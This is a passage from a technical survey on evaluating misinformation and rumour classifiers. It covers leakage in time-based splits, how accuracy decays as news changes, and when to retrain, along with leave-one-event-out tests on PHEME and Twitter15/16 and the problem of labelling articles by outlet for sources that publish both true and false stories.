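so the entry for articles i and j is large when many of the same people reposted both. The links help because people tend to repost either mostly fake news or mostly real news.

Suppose the cut-off is the end of March, with an article from January in the training set and another from June in the test set. In June, someone reposts both. If the researcher builds E from the whole dataset, the reposts link the two articles, and the classifier trains on a network containing a link that did not exist in March. Information from the test period then leaks into training, even though the researcher split the articles correctly by date.

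Kim and colleagues prevented this by applying each cut-off to articles, reposts and users. They built separate networks for training, validation and testing, and the training network contained only reposts made before the training period ended. They tested four existing network-based classifiers on the two parts of FakeNewsNet, which cover politics and celebrity gossip. F1 fell by up to 8.6 points compared with the usual evaluation. That drop reflects both the later articles and the removal of later reposts, so it doesn't measure the leak alone. Networks remained useful after the correction. On celebrity gossip, the best existing network method reached an F1 of 85.7%, against 69.1% for BERT using only the text.

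The corrected test still gives the classifier more information than a platform would have when an article first appears. The test network includes every repost up to the end of the test period, so an article from the first day has had much longer to collect reposts than one from the last day. Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, avoided this unevenness by using only the first 24 hours of each story's spread on Twitter. They also tried shorter periods and found that about two hours were enough for an AUC above 0.90. Follower counts and user profiles need similar care, because a researcher who downloads them years later gets the values at the time of download.

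Pretrained language models add another date to consider, the end of their pretraining text. Mu and colleagues note that BERT is newer than the rumour datasets they tested it on, so some information about the "later" posts may have leaked into the model during pretraining.

### Thirty-eight weeks of news in 2018

The 2019 study by Horne and colleagues was one of the first to follow a news classifier week by week. They trained it on articles from the first two weeks of February 2018 and tested it on each later week until early November without retraining it. They used the same 48 outlets throughout, which together published about 158,500 articles in the period. One task was to separate mainstream outlets from unreliable ones, and the other was to separate mainstream outlets from strongly biased (hyper-partisan) ones, as in the study's test on unseen outlets.

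The classifier was a random forest with 197 features. Of these, 99 described the article's text, 97 described its title and one recorded whether the outlet had a Wikipedia page. The text and title features covered style (such as punctuation and parts of speech), complexity, biased wording, emotion, moral vocabulary, and mentions of times and places. For each week, the researchers averaged the AUC over 20 random samples, each containing a fifth of the articles.

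| Features | Mainstream against | AUC in the training weeks | AUC after 38 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Unreliable | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| All | Hyper-partisan | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Style of the text | Unreliable | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Style of the text | Hyper-partisan | 0.83 | 0.78 |

With all the features, AUC declined slowly and fairly smoothly. With style alone, it fell by 0.20 for unreliable outlets but only 0.05 for hyper-partisan ones. Horne and colleagues suggest that this is because unreliable outlets often break news, while hyper-partisan ones mostly comment on it. Combining the features helped because some groups of features changed less than others. For example, the complexity of titles and the biased wording in them gave a weaker but steadier signal than style.

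The Wikipedia feature shows that some of the movement in such curves has causes other than ageing. The feature records only whether an outlet had a page, yet its AUC for unreliable news varied a good deal over the year. The same outlets appeared every week, so the most likely cause is a change in how many articles each one contributed, which probably moved the other curves too. Collection problems in late June also disturbed the scores by leaving very few articles for eight days in a row.

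The Wikipedia page may have made the full classifier look more durable than it was. Removing either the style features or the Wikipedia features reduced performance more than removing any other group, and because the Wikipedia information about an outlet stays fixed all year, it will slow the measured decline. It would help less with a new website that has no page yet.

AUC started lower on unseen outlets than on familiar ones, but then declined less. A plausible explanation is that part of the decline on familiar outlets occurs because the patterns a classifier learned from those particular outlets become less reliable over time. It had learned no such patterns for the unseen outlets.

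The starting value of 0.94 comes from a random split of the two training weeks, so training and test articles covered the same stories. Some of the 0.07 loss may have occurred because later articles covered different stories, and that part would have appeared in the first week after training. To measure ageing, testers should compare later weeks with that first week as well as with the random split.

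### Why some classifiers fade slowly and others collapse

How long a classifier stays accurate depends largely on what it has learned. An outlet's house style can last for years, but a rumour on Twitter may last only a few days. If a classifier scores highly by recognising particular rumours, most of what it has learned will not help on the later test data in a temporal split.

Mu and colleagues found similar losses in rumour datasets. They used PHEME, Twitter15, Twitter16 and a Chinese dataset from the social network Weibo to train classifiers to separate rumours from other posts, rather than true from false. The table gives BERT's macro-F1 in percent and the share of test posts that were near-copies of a training post, differing by about two or three words.

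| Dataset | F1, random split | F1, split by date | Near-copies, random split | Near-copies, split by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 23% | 2% |
| Twitter16 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 30% | 7% |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 73.7 | 16% | 3% |
| Weibo | 91.2 | 87.5 | 14% | 4% |

The near-copies explain only a small part of the losses. In the random split of Twitter15, BERT classified 137 of 149 test posts correctly, including all 35 near-copies. Without the near-copies, its accuracy would have been 89% instead of 92%, but it was 57% in the split by date. Most of the loss must come from something broader, such as posts that discuss the same rumour in different words. The class balance also changed, with rumours making up 55% of the training posts in the split by date but 35% of the test posts.

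In Twitter16 and Weibo, the rumours and the other posts come from different periods, so a single cut-off date would not have worked. Mu and colleagues sorted each class separately by date and put the latest fifth of each into the test set. The test rumours are therefore later than the training rumours, but they may be earlier than the other posts in the training set. A classifier could also score well by learning which period a post comes from. The small drop in performance on Weibo is therefore weak evidence that the classifier would perform as well on later posts.

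Stepanova and Ross tested a classifier that judged Reddit posts from r/Fakeddit by combining features of the title and the image. When they held out the last four months for testing, macro-F1 was moderately lower than on a random split, at 0.78 compared with 0.85. They then trained the classifier on posts up to May 2017 and tested it on five successive periods from November 2017 to November 2019. Its accuracy was 82% and 79% in the first two periods, then dropped suddenly to 48% in the third and fourth and 40% in the fifth.

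Over the same five periods, the share of fake posts fell from 76% to 31%. A program that called every post fake would have scored 76% in the first period and 31% in the last, so this change could account for much of the fall in accuracy. Accuracy still fell from 60% to 42% when the researchers gave every period the same mix of classes, so the change was not the only cause.

The test also mixes new sources with later dates. Each label in r/Fakeddit comes from the subreddit, or topic forum, where the post appeared. One of these subreddits carries text written by GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, so its posts could not have been in training data that ended in 2017. When the researchers sorted fake posts into finer classes, manipulated images were among the classes with the steadiest performance. Stepanova and Ross suggest that the subjects of doctored pictures change faster than the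 techniques for making them.

A third collapse in accuracy may come partly from the labels. Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*, trained classifiers on three months of tweets about COVID-19 and tested them on later months in a collection spanning 25 months. Accuracy drifted towards chance, and adding 11 older misinformation datasets to the training data made it slightly worse. But most of the labels came from other classifiers trained on fixed datasets. Those classifiers may also have become less accurate over time, so some of the apparent errors could be mistakes in the labels. The researchers also had people label about 400 tweets per month, which would make a better test set.

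Features that do not depend on the topic should stay useful for longer. In *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages*, Castelo, Almeida and colleagues (2019) tested this on political web pages from 2013 to 2018. They trained on each year in turn, tested on the other five, and averaged the results. Their classifier used about 160 features of style, readability and page layout, including the number of advertisements. They compared it with an earlier classifier that used about 800,000 features, among them words and word pairs. Their classifier was more accurate for every training year. It was also more accurate on a random split, at 83% against 76%, so its lead in other years does not by itself show that it lost accuracy more slowly over time.

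The averages also include tests on earlier years. Training on 2018 and testing on 2013 shows how much the two years differ, but a classifier is normally needed for news published after its training data. Averaging also hides whether performance drops more over a gap of five years than over a gap of one. A year-by-year test on a collection such as misinfo-general can show this if each result is reported separately.

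The set of outlets also changed from year to year. Castelo and colleagues took 32 pages per site for each year in which they had data, for a total of 14,240 pages from 137 sites. That is 445 combinations of site and year out of a possible 822, so the average site appeared in just over three of the six years. Layout may also have looked more stable than it was. If the researchers downloaded all the pages at about the same time, an article from 2013 would have carried the site's current design and advertisements.

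In *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are*, Gruppi, Horne and Adalı (2021) deliberately changed both the outlets and the dates between training and testing. They trained on articles from February 2018 and tested on two-week periods through the rest of the year, using only outlets absent from training. They repeated this for 50 random draws from 52 outlets. Besides text, they used a network showing which outlets copied one another's articles, built from the February data alone.

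| Features | Accuracy in February | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Style and related text features | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Word vectors and copying network | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Style and copying network | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Word vectors and simple network measures | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Style and simple network measures | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The classifier using style features lost a larger share of its lead over chance than the one in the 2019 study, although its score fell by only 0.04, compared with 0.07. With classes of nearly equal size, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5, so the style classifier's lead fell by almost a third, from 0.13 to 0.09. The lead in the 2019 study fell by about a sixth, from 0.44 to 0.37. The small loss for the style features is therefore not evidence that they are stable, because their accuracy was low to begin with. The comparison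 is rough, since the two studies used different measures.

In the last two rows, accuracy rose after February. Each test involved only about ten outlets, so gains of this size may be due to chance. Adding the copying network to word vectors gave the highest scores in both periods. The network's February version included the test outlets, though without their labels, so the result applies to outlets that already existed in February and not to a site launched in the summer.

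The way a story spreads may also remain useful for classification longer than its wording. Monti and colleagues trained a network-based classifier on stories that fact-checkers had judged one by one. It used the stories' text, their paths through Twitter and the profiles of the people who shared them. Performance declined slightly, and only after 180 days. A version that used only one chain of retweets, without the text, lost 4% after 260 days. These intervals run from the average date of the training data to the average date of the test data, so they are not directly comparable with weeks since the end of training. Each test window for whole stories held only 73 stories on average, too few to detect a small decline reliably.

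Newer tests of language models cover much shorter intervals. *LiveFact* (2026) reports that eight models' results on news from December 2025 correlated highly with their results from the month before. This suggests that the test ranks models consistently, but two adjacent months show little about how models' performance changes as they age.

### Testing a classifier that keeps learning

Many developers will retrain their classifier, in which case testing a fixed version would underestimate how well it works. The standard alternative is test-then-train evaluation. The classifier predicts the labels for each new batch of articles, the tester records the score, and the classifier then trains on that batch. This lets the tester use every article for both testing and training without testing the classifier on articles it has already learned.

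*Incremental Learning for Fake News Detection*, by Silva, Pires and Almeida, applied this method to NELA-GT-2019 and NELA-GT-2020, leaving out articles from outlets with mixed ratings. It used four simple algorithms that can learn from one article at a time. The classifiers that kept learning improved over time, while those trained only once did not sustain their performance. A repeat of the test across both years should keep only the outlets that appear in both, because the 2020 edition covers twice as many. The balance between classes also changed, with unreliable articles much rarer than reliable ones in 2019 but about as numerous in most months of 2020.

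Most test-then-train studies supply the correct label straight after each prediction. This is realistic for source-level labels, since a new article from a rated outlet has its label as soon as it appears, but not for labels that depend on a fact-check. Silva and colleagues therefore also tested delayed feedback, in which the label arrives later, and uncertain feedback, in which the classifier receives labels for only some articles. They compared updating the classifier after every article with updating it only after a mistake. The second method is closer to how a service would learn from users who report errors.

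To simulate a delay, the tester gives each label a release date and withholds the label from the classifier until then. If labels take three weeks, a classifier judging the articles of week 20 can train only on articles from week 16 and earlier. Ideally the release dates come from the fact-checks. The choice of which labels are missing should also reflect fact-checkers' preference for popular stories, because withholding labels at random would give the classifier a more representative sample than it would get in practice.

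Retraining also requires choosing how much old data to keep. Horne and colleagues retrained their random forest every week on the last two, four or eight weeks of articles, or on everything so far. In week 38, retraining raised AUC by up to 0.08 for unreliable outlets and up to 0.07 for hyper-partisan ones, compared with classifiers trained only at the start. Since the retrained and original classifiers were tested on the same articles, this is good evidence that the original ones had become outdated, and not just that the later news was harder to classify. Retraining on the last eight weeks of articles worked nearly as well as retraining on all of them.

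They also tried a method that needs less computation than full retraining. Each week, it lowers the weight of decision trees that perform badly and replaces the worst with new ones. It did almost as well but adapted slightly more slowly. All these gains are a best case, because the source-level labels arrived without delay and the outlets never changed.

Training on all the earlier data does not guarantee a steady score. The Brazilian classifiers did worse in the second half of 2022, even when Matos and colleagues trained them on every previous month. Bolsonaro was campaigning for re-election at the time and may have been making claims unlike his earlier ones, in which case more old data would not have helped.

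Frequent updates can also do harm. Suprem and colleagues updated neural networks with each month's tweets, and after a few updates accuracy was close to guessing. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Updating every two months led to a smaller decline. Weekly retraining succeeded in the 2019 study, but the researchers there built a new random forest each time, which avoids the risk of overwriting earlier learning. A tester can check for forgetting by running each updated version on a fixed set of older articles as well as on new ones.

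### Working out how often to retrain

A decay curve can suggest a first retraining schedule. Suppose a newsroom will accept a loss of 0.02 AUC and its classifier ages like the one for unreliable outlets, which lost 0.07 in 38 weeks. If the loss is linear, the calculation is

weekly loss = 0.07 / 38 ≈ 0.0018

time to lose 0.02 = 0.02 / (0.07 / 38) ≈ 11 weeks.

The same calculation gives 19 weeks for hyper-partisan outlets, where the loss was 0.04, and about four weeks for a classifier that detects unreliable outlets by style alone. If labels take four weeks to arrive, a new classifier's training data are four weeks old on its first day, so the newsroom would have to replace it after seven weeks instead of 11.

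The linear assumption may fail at the start of the curve. Suppose that 0.03 of the loss of 0.07 came in the first week, when the test articles stopped covering the same stories as the training articles. The newsroom would then exceed its limit immediately, and retraining would not solve the problem because each new classifier would also face new stories. The remaining 0.04 would build up over 37 weeks, so ageing alone would take another 18 or 19 weeks to cause a loss of 0.02. The 2021 study by Gruppi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a classifier that combined style with the copying network, whose accuracy fell by eight points between February and March and then stayed stable.

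Performance can also fall faster in later periods. Horne and colleagues saw a sharper fall near the end of their 38 weeks, around the US midterm elections, and could not tell whether the elections or the passage of time caused it. If much of the loss came in those last weeks, 11 weeks would be shorter than necessary in an ordinary spring and possibly too long before an election. The Reddit classifier held up for two periods and then lost 31 points in the next, a drop that a linear trend from the early results would not have predicted. Stepanova and Ross estimated from this that the classifier would need retraining about once a year, but they based the estimate on one fall in one dataset.

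The newsroom should therefore treat the 11 weeks as a starting point. It can label a sample of recent articles each month, compare the classifier in use with a newly trained one on that sample, and retrain early if the gap approaches 0.02. It should also run the comparison soon after a major event begins.

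## Testing on news events absent from training

The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it are labelled "true", and 78 of them contain his name. In *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, Wu and Hooi (2022) use these posts to show how a classifier can learn to recognise an event instead of judging a story. Their random split would put about 54 of the 80 posts in the training set and 18 in the test set. A classifier that labels every post containing "paul walker" as true would get nearly all 18 right, but that rule would not help it classify posts about another celebrity's death.

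A leave-one-event-out test prevents this by keeping every post about the test event out of training.

### Why posts about one event look alike

Much of the resemblance comes from how researchers collect the posts. According to Wu and Hooi, they usually take a fact-checked claim, extract keywords from it, and search for posts containing them. The posts found this way all share those keywords, which are mostly neutral names of people, places or objects. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, every post also receives the verdict on the original claim. The keywords therefore predict the label within the dataset, even though they have no bearing on whether a story is true.

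The shared verdict is sometimes wrong for an individual post. Snopes rated a claim about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because of a fabricated image. The keyword search also found a post linking to a genuine Reuters photograph, and Twitter15 labels that post false too.

Many posts are close copies of one another. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) found that one false post about Steve Jobs is repeated 12 times word for word in Twitter16 and five more times with small changes. As a result, the word "steve" is a strong sign of a false post in that dataset.

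A post's timing can also reveal its label. The first digits of a tweet's ID depend on when the user posted it. Pelrine and colleagues gave a random forest only the first three digits, and it reached a macro-F1 of 80.1% on Twitter15, where guessing would score about 25%. On PHEME it reached 43.5%, against 26.8% for guessing. Some of the Twitter15 result comes from the non-rumours, which the classifier identified almost perfectly. Dates in Twitter15 therefore reveal how its creators assembled the dataset as well as which event a post concerns.

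Giving a classifier more than a post's text does not necessarily help. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) reports that models classified test rumours accurately only when the posts closely resembled training posts, even if the user profiles, comments and images differed.

### Building the test

1. Assign every item to an event.
2. Search for near-copies in different events, then delete them or merge the events.
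3. Set one event aside for testing.
4. Choose the classifier's settings using a different event.
5. Train on all the events except the test event, and take the vocabulary and word statistics from those events only.
6. Test once, and save the prediction for each item.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until each event has served as the test event.
8. Report the size, class mix and score of each event, along with the score of a program that always gives the most common training label.

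The tester must first decide what counts as one event. The Sydney siege in PHEME, for example, produced several rumours. If the tester holds out only one of them, the classifier will still learn the names and places involved from posts about the others. That test suits a newsroom already covering the siege, but a newsroom preparing for the next crisis needs a test that holds out the whole siege. An event can also be much broader, like the COVID-19 pandemic, which Verhoeven and colleagues held out of misinfo-general.

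Long-running affairs are harder to divide into events. Reports about Hillary Clinton's emails caused new scandals on several dates in 2016. Treating each date as a separate event would leave the same people and accusations in both training and test data. A workable rule is to merge two stories if a reader of the first would already know the main people and the dispute in the second.

When a dataset has no event labels, software can group items by similarity of meaning. Shen, Oin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* for datasets without an official split, then divided the groups between training, validation and testing in the ratio 3:1:1. If items must be too similar to share a group, one event will break into several groups and end up on both sides of the split. Reading a sample of the most similar pairs of items across the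 split will show whether this has happened.

Posts about different events can be near-copies of each other, because people reuse old photographs and captions, and one post may mention two attacks. To find such copies, the tester can replace links and usernames with placeholders and compute the Levenshtein distance between posts, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Mu and colleagues used a limit of 20, equivalent to two or three different words. That limit is too high for very short posts, where 20 changes could produce an unrelated text, so it should vary with length. If only a few posts match, the tester can delete them from the training data, but many matches suggest that the two events are the same.

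Kochkina and colleagues used the Charlie Hebdo shooting for tuning because it was a large event with a fairly even mix of labels. They chose the settings that worked best on it and then reported its score along with the others, so that score is not a fully independent test. A cleaner method is to choose a new tuning event from the training events for each test event. With five events, this means training on three, tuning on a fourth, optionally retraining on all four, and testing on the fifth.

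The standard procedure also lets the classifier train on events that happened after the test event. To imitate real use more closely, the tester can train only on events that ended before the test event began, but in a dataset with nine events this leaves very little training data for testing on the early ones. Twitter15 has 298 events, so leaving out one at a time would mean training 298 classifiers and testing most of them on only a few posts. It is more practical to divide the events into five or ten groups and leave out one group at a time.

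### Results on PHEME, event by event

Kochkina and colleagues applied the procedure to PHEME in 2018. Their best classifier was a neural network trained on three tasks together: predicting whether a thread was about a rumour, whether each reply supported or denied it, and whether the rumour was true, false or unverified. The table gives its results, in percent, on the third task for the five largest events. The "always true" column is calculated from the label counts.

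| Event left out | Rumour threads | True / false / unverified | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "true" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo | 458 | 193 / 116 / 149 | 36.9 | 42.1 | 32.7 |
| Sydney siege | 522 | 382 / 86 / 54 | 57.5 | 73.2 | 35.0 |
| Ferguson | 284 | 10 / 8 / 266 | 33.8 | 3.5 | 18.9 |
| Ottawa shooting | 470 | 329 / 72 / 69 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 35.2 |
| Germanwings crash | 238 | 94 / 111 / 33 | 42.0 | 39.5 | 42.9 |

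On three of the five events, the network was less accurate than a baseline that labelled every rumour true. But it identified some of the false and unverified rumours, which the baseline could not, and its macro-F1 over all five events was 39.6%, compared with 22.6% for the baseline.

Ferguson was the hardest event for every model in the study. Journalists had left 94% of its rumours unverified, but only 18% of the rumours in the other four events. A classifier trained on those four therefore scores low on Ferguson partly because the mix of labels is different, and not only because the names and subjects are unfamiliar.

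The researchers then repeated the test with all nine events. Although this gave the classifiers more training data, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 40.5% for the three-task network and from 45.4% to 31.4% for a version trained on veracity alone. Macro-F1 also fell for every model except the three-task network, whose score rose from 39.6% to 40.5%.

Kochkina and colleagues explain that the five large events are real crises that produced true, false and unverified rumours, while each of the four small extra events centres on a single rumour. Nearly all the threads in a small event therefore share a label. Of the 229 rumour threads about the singer Prince and Toronto, for example, 222 are false. A classifier that misjudges that one rumour can get nearly the whole event wrong. The paper describes the small events as false or unverified rumours, but 59 of the 61 rumour threads in the Gurlitt event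 are true.

An accuracy of 49.2% on 1,972 threads is about 970 correct answers, and 40.5% on 2,402 threads is about 973. Adding the 430 threads from the small events therefore added only about three correct answers. Either the network failed on almost all the new threads, or training on the small events made it worse on the large ones. Comparing scores on the five large events with and without the small ones in training would show which happened.

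Results on the PHEME dataset give little reason to trust a classifier's confidence on a new event, which a newsroom would have to do if it sent only the uncertain cases to a person. Kochkina and Liakata (2020), in *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models*, used PHEME's Charlie Hebdo threads to train a second classifier that rejects predictions likely to be wrong, then tested it on the other eight events. It rejected 1,057 of about 1,950 threads, which raised accuracy from 27.8% on all the threads to 39.9% on those that remained. Always answering "true" would have scored about 45% on all the threads. The same method raised accuracy from 67.1% to 80.6% on Twitter15, where the test posts did not come from separate events, though the datasets and tasks also differ.

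### Pooled scores and averages over events

A study can combine results from different events in two ways. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of 900 threads right in one event and 30% of 100 threads in another.

Pooled accuracy = (900 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.30) / 1,000 = 75%

Average over events = (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%

Pooled accuracy estimates the share of future threads the classifier would get right if they came from large and small events in the same proportions. The average over events is a better guide to its accuracy on the next event, whose size nobody knows yet. The choice can also affect how large an improvement looks. Raising accuracy on the small event from 30% to 60% would add three points to the pooled score but 15 to the average.

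Kochkina and colleagues pooled their results. Averaging the scores for the five events in the table instead lowers accuracy from 49.2% to 46.9% and macro-F1 from 39.6% to 32.9%. *Simple Open Stance Classification for Rumour Analysis* (2017), which tested stance classifiers on PHEME by leaving out one rumour at a time, reports averages over rumours, so its scores would have to be recalculated before they could be compared with pooled ones.

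Neither summary shows how much the result depends on the choice of events. If the five events were a random sample of crises, the 95% confidence interval for average accuracy would run from roughly 30% to 64%. Narrowing that interval would require more events, rather than more training runs with new random seeds or more threads about the same five events.

### Where the reported gap of 38% comes from

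Reports that scores on PHEME drop by up to about 38% when the test events are new most likely come from Khoo, Chieu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions*. Their model, which read each post together with its replies, did much worse on PHEME than on Twitter15 and Twitter16. They had split PHEME by event but the other two datasets at random, so they tried a random split of PHEME too, and the same model's macro-F1 rose from 39.5% to 77.4%. The difference is 37.9 percentage points, although the paper's text gives it as 37.5. As a share of the random-split score, the loss is 49%, so "38%" is accurate only if it means percentage points.

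Pelrine and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained RoBERTa on four events and tested it on Charlie Hebdo. Its macro-F1 was 58.7 points lower than on a random split. They also quote scores for *VRoC* (2021), a rumour classifier whose developers trained it both with and without held-out events to compare it fairly with earlier work. In *On Unifying Misinformation Detection*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a model on rumours, clickbait, biased news and fake articles together. The table compares these results with those of Mu and colleagues for BERT, all as macro-F1 in percent.

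| Study | What the classifier had to decide | Random split | Unseen events | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues | True, false or unverified | 77.4 | 39.5 | 37.9 |
| Pelrine and colleagues | True, false or unverified (Charlie Hebdo only) | 87.7 | 29.0 | 58.7 |
| *VRoC* | True, false or unverified (Charlie Hebdo only) | 66.7 | 51.3 | 15.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | True or false | 92.5 | 44.7 | 47.8 |
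| Mu and colleagues | Rumour or not | 84.8 | 70.7 | 14.1 |

The gap is smallest in the last row, where the classifier only had to separate rumours from other posts. Wording may help with that task whatever the news event, since a rumour often reads like an unconfirmed report. But the post may not contain the facts that determine whether the report turns out to be true.

RoBERTa scored 29.0% on Charlie Hebdo, no better than choosing among the three labels at random, which would score about 33%. BERT-Tiny, with about one ninetieth as many parameters, did better at 36.5%, despite scoring only 67.3% on the random split. Pelrine and colleagues ran each model once on this single event, so the order of the models may be due to chance. Even so, a high score on the random split did not carry over to the new event.

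The choice of measure accounts for part of the gap in the study by Lee and colleagues. Accuracy fell by 28 points, from 92.9% to 64.7%, while macro-F1 fell by 48. After they removed the unverified rumours, four of the nine events each contained only true rumours or only false ones. In such an event, a single mistake introduces a class with an F1 of zero, so macro-F1 cannot exceed 50% even if every other answer is right. Averaging F1 over events, as their description suggests they did, would therefore exaggerate the drop. The two setups also differed because, for the event test, they trained part of the model without any rumour data.

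Recent studies split PHEME in different ways. In 2025, Wan and colleagues rearranged its posts by sentiment to test for shortcuts. In 2026, Shen and colleagues kept each event in a single part of the split, and their model, which reads both text and images, reached an accuracy of 86.0%. This is much higher than the results for unseen events in the table, but the task was probably to separate rumours from other posts. Shen and colleagues count 1,972 PHEME posts as fake, which is exactly the number of rumours in the five largest events, and more than half of those rumours were true. The closest comparison is therefore with Mu and colleagues. Calling every post "real" would score about 66% if the test set had the same class mix as the whole dataset.

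### Separating hundreds of smaller events

PHEME has too few events to show whether the problem is general. Wu and Hooi report 298 events in Twitter15 and 182 in Twitter16. They used event identifiers that they say were publicly released with the datasets, but Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues had found no event labels in either one. Anyone repeating the test should therefore first check which files contain the identifiers.

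Wu and Hooi tested eight existing models. Four were language models such as BERT, and four relied on how posts spread or on the users involved. They made a single split in which no event appeared in both training and test data, rather than leaving out one event at a time. They ran each model 20 times. The table gives the range of average accuracy across the eight models, in percent.

| Dataset | Events mixed | Events separated |
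|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2 | 30.5–42.8 |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2 | 28.8–44.3 |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2 | 37.3–43.4 |

Each dataset had four classes of nearly equal size, so guessing would score about 25%. The models kept some ability to classify new events but lost most of their advantage over guessing. On Twitter15, a small network that averaged the words in a post and its replies reached 48.7%, higher than any of the eight models. The 20 runs measure how much scores vary with training, but not with the choice of test events. This limitation matters most for PHEME, where five events supply 96% of the sampled posts.

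The drop was smaller on PHEME, mainly because the models started lower. Wu and Hooi attribute this to PHEME's annotators judging each post separately, but the annotators were journalists who grouped posts into stories and judged each story. A more likely explanation is that PHEME's large events contain stories with different verdicts, so recognising the event reveals less about the label than it does in Twitter15.

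Separating events does not remove every shortcut. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine posts from several older collections, some of which supplied only one class. All the Twitter16 posts from one of these collections are true, and they spread unusually fast. Wu and Hooi trained a random forest using only the number of interactions with each post and the period those interactions covered. With events separated, it scored 55.6% on Twitter16, more than any of the eight models, but only 26.9% on PHEME, which comes from a single collection.

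Wu and Hooi's method may benefit from another shortcut. It adds a summary of each publisher's other posts, and it beat the best existing model by 19 points on Twitter15 and 21 on Twitter16, but by only three on PHEME. For most publishers in Twitter15, nearly all posts have the same label, and an event split allows the same publisher to appear in training and testing. The gain could come from recognising publishers, which would help with new events but not with new accounts. Withholding the test publishers as well as the test events from training would measure how much of the gain remains.

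### Adding a few posts from the new event

An older design gives the classifier the beginning of the story. *Classifying Tweet Level Judgements of Rumours in Social Media* (Lukasik, Cohn and Bontcheva, 2015) used tweets about seven rumours from the 2011 riots in England, such as one that rioters had attacked a children's hospital in Birmingham. The classifier labelled each tweet as supporting, denying or questioning a rumour, but did not assess whether the rumour was true.

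They first left out one whole rumour at a time. The best version was 72% accurate, barely above the 68% from always giving the most common training label. They then moved the first few tweets about the target rumour into training. To keep the comparison fair, they excluded the first 50 tweets from every test set, however many of them the classifier had trained on. Adding ten labelled tweets raised accuracy to around 80%, and further tweets added little. The other rumours were still necessary, because classifiers trained only on the target rumour did about as well as always giving the most common label.

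Some of the gain may come from learning which stance is common in the target rumour. Of the 3,157 tweets about a fire at a Miss Selfridge shop, 3,150 supported the rumour, compared with 177 of the 632 about the London Eye.

This design needs a change to test a veracity classifier, because tweets about one rumour can take different stances but share a verdict on whether it is true. One labelled tweet in the training data would therefore reveal the verdict for the rest. The tester should instead add early posts about some of an event's rumours to the training data and test on its other rumours. For the Sydney siege, that would mean training on the first rumours that journalists resolved and testing on later ones, using only verdicts available at the time.

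The right design depends on when the newsroom will use the classifier. In the first hours of a crisis, nobody has checked anything, so leave-one-event-out is the closest match. Once reporters have resolved a few rumours, the design with early posts is more realistic, and it will usually give a higher score. A random split of posts matches a much later stage, when fact-checkers have judged most of the stories and only need to label more posts about them.

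### The days after scandals and debates

Bozarth and Budak tested whether classifiers make more mistakes when a major event interrupts the news. They chose five scheduled events from the 2016 US presidential campaign, including two debates, and four dates on which campaign scandals broke. For each date, they trained five classifiers on earlier articles and tested them on articles from the next three, five or seven days. They compared the error rates with those after ten randomly chosen dates.

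Error rates barely changed for four of the classifiers. The exception, which relies only on who shares which articles, had a false-positive rate 10 percentage points higher after scandals than after the random dates. Bozarth and Budak suggest that people may briefly have changed what they shared. If so, a classifier that ignores wording can still fail during breaking news, because the signals it uses also change.

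The text classifiers' steady results do not show that they can handle unseen events, because articles from the days after a scandal cover many other subjects and shared outlets and running stories with the training data. The kinds of event are also hard to compare. The scandals of 7 October came two days before a debate, and those of 6 November two days before the election, so even the three-day windows overlapped.

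All three text classifiers, and the one based on sharing, flagged credible articles about scandals more often than credible articles about policy or the election. This difference appeared when the articles were sorted by topic, but not when they were grouped by date. Only 8.9% of all articles were about scandals, so an average over several days could easily hide errors on them. A test of breaking news should therefore score articles about the event separately from everything else published that week.

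Four of the five classifiers also classified articles labeled fake as credible more often when they were about the election than when they were about other topics. However, articles were labeled according to their outlet, and Bozarth and Budak point out that unreliable sites may have published mostly accurate election stories. Some of the apparent errors could therefore have been correct classifications of true articles.

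## Testing on sources that publish both true and false stories

In September 2022, NewsGuard's score for Fox News was 57 out of 100, three points below its threshold for a reliable site. Ad Fontes Media, another company that rates news outlets, gave it the equivalent of 61. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, put these and other ratings on a common scale. A researcher who labels articles by outlet and uses 60 as the cutoff would label every Fox News story unreliable with NewsGuard's ratings and reliable with Ad Fontes's.

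A mixed-veracity source is an outlet that publishes both true and false stories, or one that raters place between reliable and unreliable, as they do Fox News. Testers can't use source-level labels to measure whether a classifier can tell such an outlet's true stories from its false ones, no matter how they split the data.

### How an outlet ends up in the middle

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates an outlet "Mixed" for several failed fact-checks or for poor sourcing, so the rating does not always mean that the outlet has published false stories. The weights in its formula show how this can happen. Suppose MBFC scores each of the four parts from 0 (best) to 10. An outlet with no failed fact-checks, but with 7 for sourcing, 8 for transparency and 10 for one-sidedness, gets

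0.40 × 0 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.10 × 10 = 4.75.

An outlet with 8 for failed fact-checks, 4 for sourcing, 4 for transparency and 5 for one-sidedness gets

0.40 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 5.7.

Both scores fall in the "Mixed" band, which runs from 4.5 to 6.4, although fact-checkers have caught only the second outlet publishing errors.

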